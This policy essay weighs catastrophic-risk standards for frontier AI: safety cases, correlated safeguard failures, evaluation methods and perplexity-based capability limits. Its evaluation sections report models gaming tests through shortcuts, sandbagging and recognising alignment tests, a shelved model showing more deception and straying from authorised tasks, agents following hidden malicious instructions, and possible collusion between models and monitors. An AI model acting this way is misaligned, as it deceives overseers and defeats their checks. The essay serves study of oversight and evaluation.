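None of these documents goes as far as Altman did at the Security Council. If no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and one with a 0.1% chance are both unacceptable. So is every highly capable model, since nobody can show that the chance is zero. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that Altman thinks AI probably won't kill everyone but does not entirely rule it out. Continuing to build AI while believing this means accepting some level of risk.

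He may have meant something less literal. In the Politico interview he said that people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a serious loss of control to AI as an example of the second kind. The distinction is sensible. A hospital can restore its records and improve its defences after an attack, so harms can be weighed against benefits there, but nobody could learn from a permanent loss of control in the same way.

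Developers still have to judge likelihood after this sorting. A model that can lock up a hospital's records might also be able to shut down a power grid, and a developer that releases it has to decide that a grid shutdown is unlikely enough. Refusing to proceed isn't always the safest course either, because the world may be worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place. Developers have used this argument for years to justify racing, and it is weakest where a common standard binds all of them.

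Altman's refusal to treat a small number as good enough is more defensible than it sounds if taken literally, because small risks add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five developers each release four models a year, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. After ten years there are 200 models, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, even though a regulator that assessed one model at a time would never have seen a risk above 0.1%.

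### Targets in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear regulators accepted long ago that they could not demand zero risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks per reactor-year are a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to break down, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactive material. Core damage does not always lead to a catastrophe for the public. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactivity.

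Aviation targets look far stricter, partly because they use a smaller unit. Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition, one that would typically destroy the aircraft and kill most people aboard, should have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. No single failure, however improbable, may cause such a condition.

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potential failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them, which allowed each failure once in a billion flight hours.

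An AI regulator could not repeat that calculation, because it has no long accident record and no credible list of the ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. It would also have to choose a unit, because a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per model is a very different standard from a 0.1% chance per year or per million conversations.

Testing alone cannot supply the missing number either. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000, provided the trials resemble real use. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Even then, the trials may not resemble real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

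Even the nuclear numbers deserve some suspicion. Five commercial reactors suffered severe core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the American benchmark, although many of those years come from plants designed before the benchmark existed. The targets have still been useful because they make engineers trace how a plant could fail and spend money on the weakest point, which is worthwhile even when the final figure is wrong.

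Even if zero risk is unattainable and nobody trusts the risk estimates, a standard can put the burden of proof on the developer by assuming that a model has an ability until tests rule it out. It can require developers to address a fixed list of scenarios and publish a range for each estimate, which others can later compare with what happens. It can follow British safety law, which requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the effort or expense of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It can also require developers to put their whole argument in writing and let someone else look for flaws in it.

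### Safety cases

The written argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator had to explain why its own platform was safe, because a checklist written for all platforms might miss dangers specific to one.

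A safety case for the model in the hospital example might begin with the claim that its release will not enable a gang to shut down a hospital network. Two further claims would support this, that the model refuses nearly all requests to help with such an attack and that monitoring catches the rest before an attack succeeds. Each claim is backed by evidence, such as the results of a month in which hired experts tried to get around the refusals. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for instance by pointing out that the experts never tried splitting the attack into harmless-looking requests.

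A known weakness of safety cases is that whoever writes one sets out to prove the system safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

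On 28 September 2026, five days after Altman spoke to the Security Council, his company, OpenAI, published early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

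*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The document must cover how training discourages misaligned behaviour, how isolated environments contain the model, and how monitors watch it. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A colleague looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on the case.

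The dissent report is the best part of the design because it directly addresses the weakness that the Nimrod review exposed. Its value depends on whether the colleague feels free to write a damaging one. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is their side of a dispute, but a procedure that relies on internal dissent is unusually vulnerable to such fear. Everyone with a veto also works for the company whose run they would be stopping.

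OpenAI acknowledges that the guidelines fall short of those in older industries. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. An engineer writing a safety case for a reactor can rely on well-understood physics and decades of data about how pumps and valves fail, whereas an AI model may gain new abilities during the training run that the case covers.

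This admission is hard to reconcile with the proposal Altman had just made. If a developer should not train without a strong case for control, and the leading developer cannot yet write one of nuclear or aviation quality, then either a weaker case must be enough or training should wait. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

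### When safeguards fail together

Much of the reassurance in a safety case comes from having several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names three that are meant to reinforce each other: monitoring, alignment and security measures. They reinforce each other less if they fail for the same reasons.

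Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten (again, these numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in a thousand attempts. Now suppose that in one attempt in twenty, a single cause defeats all three at once. In the remaining attempts they fail independently, just often enough to keep each barrier's overall failure rate at one in ten. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, which is almost exactly one in twenty, or fifty times higher than before. Yet someone who tested each barrier separately would still find that it failed one time in ten.

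At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors, and three cores melted. For AI, the most worrying shared cause may be the models themselves. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and its monitoring already relies on automated investigators. If the model in training, the monitor and the defender share a blind spot, or if one colludes with another, three safeguards could provide little more protection than one. A useful standard would therefore require developers to test their barriers together and list the causes that could defeat more than one.

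### OpenAI and its own bar

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tightened security, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Later that month it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

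OpenAI deserves credit for acting on "cannot rule out" instead of waiting for proof. It is less clear whether the company followed its framework exactly. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but some work on Astra continued under the new controls. If those controls were the Critical standard, OpenAI complied by writing the standard when it needed it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. By then the company had also said it would revise the framework.

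OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed a different kind of test. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards for alignment. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision shows that a company's own standards can stop a release without a regulator's involvement, even in a fierce commercial race.

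OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An outsider would need both models' test results and the pass mark OpenAI had set beforehand to know whether the model had improved or the pass mark had changed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that month that four independent groups would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The groups can report what they find, but OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable.

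## Measuring capabilities so that countries can compare results

OpenAI rated Astra's cyber ability as Critical based on its own tests. Another laboratory might have tested the same model with fewer tools or less time and rated it lower. If governments want to agree on what happens when a model crosses a threshold, they need tests that produce roughly the same result in Tokyo as in London.

### What a capability test leaves out

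A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Cybench, for example, is a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. In each one, the testers hide a short string of text, called a flag, behind a weakness in a computer system or a cipher. The model uses ordinary software tools to look for the flag until it finds it, gives up or reaches a set limit. A program checks the answer, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed.

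A high score doesn't show whether the model would attack anyone unprompted, whether a criminal could get past its safeguards, or how much better the criminal would do with the model than with a search engine. Each of these takes a separate kind of test, and the network of AI safety institutes, now known as NAAIMES, left all three out of its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document mainly covers questions that a computer can grade. It leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other guidance, although agents now pose much of the risk.

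Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may have lacked a tool, misread clumsy instructions or refused to help. Elicitation is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, attempts and computing time. Too little of it makes a dangerous model look safe, but repeatedly adjusting the prompt to suit particular questions can make a model look more capable than it is. As a starting point, NAAIMES recommends tuning the setup on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results only for the rest, which the tester should not look at during tuning.

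### What two laboratories must agree on

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists what an evaluation report should disclose. Together with the network's advice, it gives a fair outline of what a common standard would have to fix:

- The model, meaning the exact version, its settings and the state of its safeguards. The company that hosts it matters too, because some hosts compress models to save money, which can make them weaker.
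- The tools and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps.
- The number of attempts at each task, and the way testers combine the results.
- The computing budget, often counted in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.
- The grading rules, with a check of any automated grader against human judgement.
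- The checks on validity: how testers looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use in a test can alone change the conclusion about what it can do. When AISI tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI sensibly treats this kind of score as a lower bound on a model's capability.

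A standard also has to choose between making scores comparable and measuring each model's full ability. If every laboratory uses the same harness, differences in score come from the models, but the harness may suit some models badly. Scores come closer to a model's real ability when each laboratory builds its own best setup, but a difference between two models may then reflect only the skill of their testers. NAAIMES would always keep the grading identical, but let prompts and settings vary when the goal is to find out what a model can do.

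Best-effort testing seems right for safety thresholds, because attackers will try to get as much as they can out of a model. Laboratories could also run tests with a fixed setup to check that their results agree. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different systems. The request makes sense because customers use Codex, but it would be awkward to rank all competitors using software made by one of them.

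### How the number of tries decides the result

Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task 20% of the time in one try. The chance that it fails ten independent tries in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If a standard sets its threshold at a 50% success rate, the model will be well below the threshold in a laboratory that allows one try and far above it in one that allows ten. It crosses the threshold between three tries, where its chance of success is 49%, and four, where it is 59%.

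Both laboratories have measured correctly, and which figure matters depends on the danger. A hacker who can see immediately whether an attack has worked can try again. If each try cost $50 and one in five worked, a success would cost $250 on average. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might lose weeks of work and scarce materials with each failure, so the success rate for a single try would be closer to the real risk. OpenAI's playbook suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, which would help governments tell these cases apart.

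The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If "20%" instead means that the model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, extra tries do not raise its success rate. Laboratories would therefore need to share results for each task as well as the average.

### The institutes' joint tests

The institutes have run joint tests three times. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, ran a pilot on one model, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore. In a second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) examined whether results change with the language of the test. The third and largest exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants. The United States is not among them, although the testers used a version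 of Cybench from the US testing center.

One part of the third exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks included an openly harmful request, while others had a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent had to read. On average, the larger model behaved safely about 46% of the time and the smaller one about 23%.

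People and two other models graded the results. Depending on the language, the better automated grader disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the worse one on 23% to 41%, usually by being too lenient. These disagreement rates are about as large as the gap between the two agents, so a standard that relied on automated graders alone could easily rank models in the wrong order. Human graders also differed from one another. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57% in the Canadian team's appendix to the report and 60% in the French team's.

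The Canadian team also noticed that agents often completed a harmful task in English but got only partway through it in Farsi. The team concluded that this was because the models were less capable in Farsi, not because they were better behaved, and it expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. A model can therefore score well on safety because its abilities are limited, and that score may fall when a more capable version is released.

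In the cybersecurity part, teams from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two openly released models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier exercises. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and then varied one setting at a time. On Intercode, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and the other on 49%, so the number of attempts affects the results in practice. The uncertainty in the success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts.

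Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens improved performance very little, unlike in AISI's tests with larger budgets. These models seem to have been too weak to use the extra tokens, and one of them got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning in 55% of its runs. A budget that is more than enough for one generation of models may be much too small for the next, so a standard should specify how to choose the budget instead of setting a number.

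Some of the failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's, and a wrong file name in one task's instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues also found that one model did worse at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, but they name one model in their analysis and the other in their list of key findings.

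The exercise did not show that national laboratories reach the same answer independently, because Singapore ran the main fraud tests for everyone and the cybersecurity teams agreed on a setup before dividing the variations among themselves. Chemists check whether laboratories agree independently by sending identical samples to several of them and comparing the results. In a blind version of the exercise, each institute would receive the same model and written standard and report its score before seeing anyone else's.

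### Compute, benchmarks and task length as triggers

A standard also needs a measurement for determining which models face further duties. Lawmakers have relied mostly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶, ten times as many.

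A developer can work out this figure before training starts. Suppose it has 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed. Together they do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the training run passes the EU's threshold after about two weeks and California's after nearly five months. If the developer stops after three months, only the EU's duties apply. The measurement isn't affected if the model behaves differently in a test, but the regulator still has to know that the run took place.

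Compute triggers weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, for example by improving their training methods or by training small models on the output of large ones. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year (an invented rate), a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028. A dangerous model could then fall far below California's threshold, while many ordinary models exceeded it because chips had become cheaper. Developers can also have a model use more computing on each problem after release, which a training threshold doesn't count. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models below it, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, but both would have to keep pace with the technology.

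Benchmark scores are closer to what regulators care about, but the choice of benchmark can decide which company has to comply. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A regulatory threshold of 165 would have covered Astra but not Fable on the overall index, and Fable but not Astra on software engineering. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones approach full marks. OpenAI has suggested another measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

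The third kind of trigger is the length of task that a model can complete, a measure METR set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give models the same tasks, and estimate how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. That length had doubled about every seven months over six years. A legislator can understand "a day's work" more easily than 10²⁶ operations or an index score of 165.

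The measure can vary widely depending on how the tests are graded. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If the law's trigger were an eight-hour working day, whether GPT-5.4 met it would depend on whether graders counted those successes.

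Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies may not define a task as METR does, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap close to that size would make the trigger unusable without agreed tasks. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One likely reason is the cost of paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each task for comparison.

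A sensible standard would probably combine these triggers. Compute could determine which developers have to test their models, since it is easy to calculate and available early, and the test results could determine what those developers have to do next. Regulators would also need a rule for updates, because companies revise their models every few weeks or months. OpenAI's June blueprint calls for "clear thresholds" for re-evaluating later versions of models but doesn't propose any.

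### Measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement

None of these triggers directly measures how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its blueprint, OpenAI asked CAISI to develop ways of measuring this as an urgent priority, in cooperation with developers, academics and other countries. OpenAI also published its own figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the use of agents inside the company, how researchers spend their time, and outputs such as experiments and lines of code changed.

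OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

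The share of longer tasks that agents finish nearly tripled in seven months, but these figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The success rate can rise without any improvement in the models as researchers learn what agents are good at, and it can fall while the models improve if researchers assign harder tasks.

The figures also don't show how much faster research is going. If agents took over half the hours in a project and finished their part instantly, the project would go at most twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. It would speed up less if everyone was waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. Counting output can make the speedup look larger. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's agents produced more than three days of research output for every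 day of human work, but that people had needed to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Before governments could compare companies' progress, the companies would need shared rules for what counts as a task, who estimates how long it would take a person, and how much human help disqualifies a success. An outside assessor could then draw a random sample from all of a company's research work, including tasks nobody gave to an agent. This would remove the bias in the choice of tasks, but the company would have to let outsiders see some of its most valuable secrets.

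### Models that recognise tests

A laboratory can follow every rule and still get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently during the test. A model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, for example because it expects a high score to delay its release. Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that high scores could block its deployment or cause its developers to remove the ability being tested. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. In 52% of the samples, however, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test. It found no such signs in a comparison version without the threat.

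The result is reassuring about that model in that test, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the threat was real, since a model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to behave honestly. Apollo could notice the suspicion only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning, so a standard should require that access for testers. Even this may not be enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and NAAIMES describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

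Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the institutes' third exercise, an agent agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a social security number, but it described the task as a simulation and warned against doing such things in real life. The agent might have refused a real request. Testers can reduce the problem by making their simulated tools more realistic, and regulators could compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

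### Benchmarks and real work

Even when a benchmark score is reported honestly, it can be a poor guide to what a model can do outside the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons: benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the test. To get closer to real work, Epoch gave models some of its own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees.

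*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, and none met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had roughly the same score on Epoch's benchmark index, but on real work Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. A regulator that relied on the index would have rated the two models about equal.

Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, and a different set of tasks can reverse the ranking. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity, despite its weakness in software engineering. Both rankings may be right about the work they cover. An international standard should therefore use tasks that resemble the particular harm being assessed. A test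 of whether a model could help attack a hospital should use networks like those in hospitals, and skilled people should check at least some of the results by hand.

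## Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how far AI's general ability may exceed people's. This is much broader than a test of help with a hospital attack, which covers one danger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say AI should empower people and leave them in control of their future, and they give this as the reason both for building AI and for limiting it.

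### Successive limits, with no number yet

Under the proposal, AI developers would agree on a limit to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Before exceeding that limit, or any later one, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

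The limits would apply even to well-behaved models. Altman and Brockman argue that even if developers built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A model could therefore pass every test for misalignment and still be too capable to build. This is stricter than OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework.

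Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't. They left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In a short commentary on the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair for limits that have no number and can loosen over time. But the demand for safeguards would constrain the company if someone outside it decided what evidence was good enough and could reject evidence that wasn't.

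OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, calling it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published scores for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, although he knew the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

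### How perplexity works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. To measure perplexity, testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If there are N words and the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

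Suppose a model gave the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The formula inverts that fraction to get 64, then takes the cube root, because there are three words, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

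Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss. In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

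If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% at a score of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Such small differences can reflect larger gains in ability, because models learn the easy predictions first. A model needs only grammar to guess that a noun will follow "the", but it may need to follow an entire proof to predict the last line.

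### Comparing scores between companies

In practice, models predict tokens instead of whole words. Each company's tokenizer splits text using its own vocabulary, so an average per token means something different at each company.

Suppose two models each give the same 120-character passage a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, or 60 bits, where a bit is one halving of probability. They have predicted the passage equally well. But if one model's tokenizer splits it into 30 tokens and the other's into 20, the first model averages 2 bits per token, a perplexity of 4, and the second averages 3 bits, a perplexity of 8. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference, since both models average half a bit per character.

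The problem can arise even within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for this.

Bits per character are useful for comparing models only if everyone tests on the same text, because some texts are much easier to predict than others. OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Nobody outside the company can repeat that test, and recent models may score well on it partly because developers now train them on more code.

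Both problems look solvable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, has done something similar for 19 open-weight models, using texts written after the models' training data ended and scores that do not depend on the tokenizer. Scores on web pages, code and miscellaneous text rose and fell together, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code did not distort its results much.

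Even a perfectly comparable score would lack a human reference point. Altman and Brockman want limits relative to human ability, but language models surpassed people at predicting the next word years ago, long before they could do most office work. A model's perplexity therefore doesn't show how far it exceeds human ability. Somebody would have to relate each score to human abilities by other means.

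### The case for the yardstick

Pachocki's main argument is that a model's intelligence comes from prediction. He thinks most other AI techniques harness an ability that pretraining has already created, so anyone who wants to follow AI's progress should track improvements in prediction.

Perplexity also has practical advantages over the measures that lawmakers use now. Developers can calculate it before the later stages of training give a model its full abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a limit on compute, it also reflects improvements in training methods. This is important because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the company's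 disclosure in December. That is too few for California's law to cover them.

Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses of perplexity scores. They are hard to compare across companies, and they miss advances outside pretraining. They also don't correspond to the tests that developers act on, so nobody can infer from a score of 0.70 whether a model can hack into a hospital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The fourth weakness is that perplexity has an unknown floor. Part of every text is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but nobody knows how much, so developers can't tell whether 0.68 is close to the best possible score.

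### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss "an excellent research tool" and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it.

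The main limitation is that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable, since it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage that comes afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures in the table.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
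|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities "but not an upper bound", which a limit needs.

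This objection is strong, and OpenAI's history supports it. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more useful. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would probably slow OpenAI more now than in 2024.

Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a straight-line model to the 19 open-weight systems, predicting each one's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity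 could at most halve the speed of progress. It might well slow progress by less, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money and staff into other ways of improving their models.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

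A developer could make a model score worse on perplexity by halving every probability it assigns and spreading the freed half evenly over 100,000 possible tokens. The most likely token would stay the same, so a user who always takes the model's first choice would get exactly the same text. But the perplexity would nearly double. A log-perplexity of 0.76, for example, would rise to about 1.4, which is worse than GPT-3.5's.

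A competent auditor would catch both tricks by reading the code and the training data, or by training the model a little further to see whether the lost ability came back. Gaming is harder to identify when a company has a legitimate reason for a change that also worsens the score, such as training its models to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always say what counts as gaming, but they think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, which seems right.

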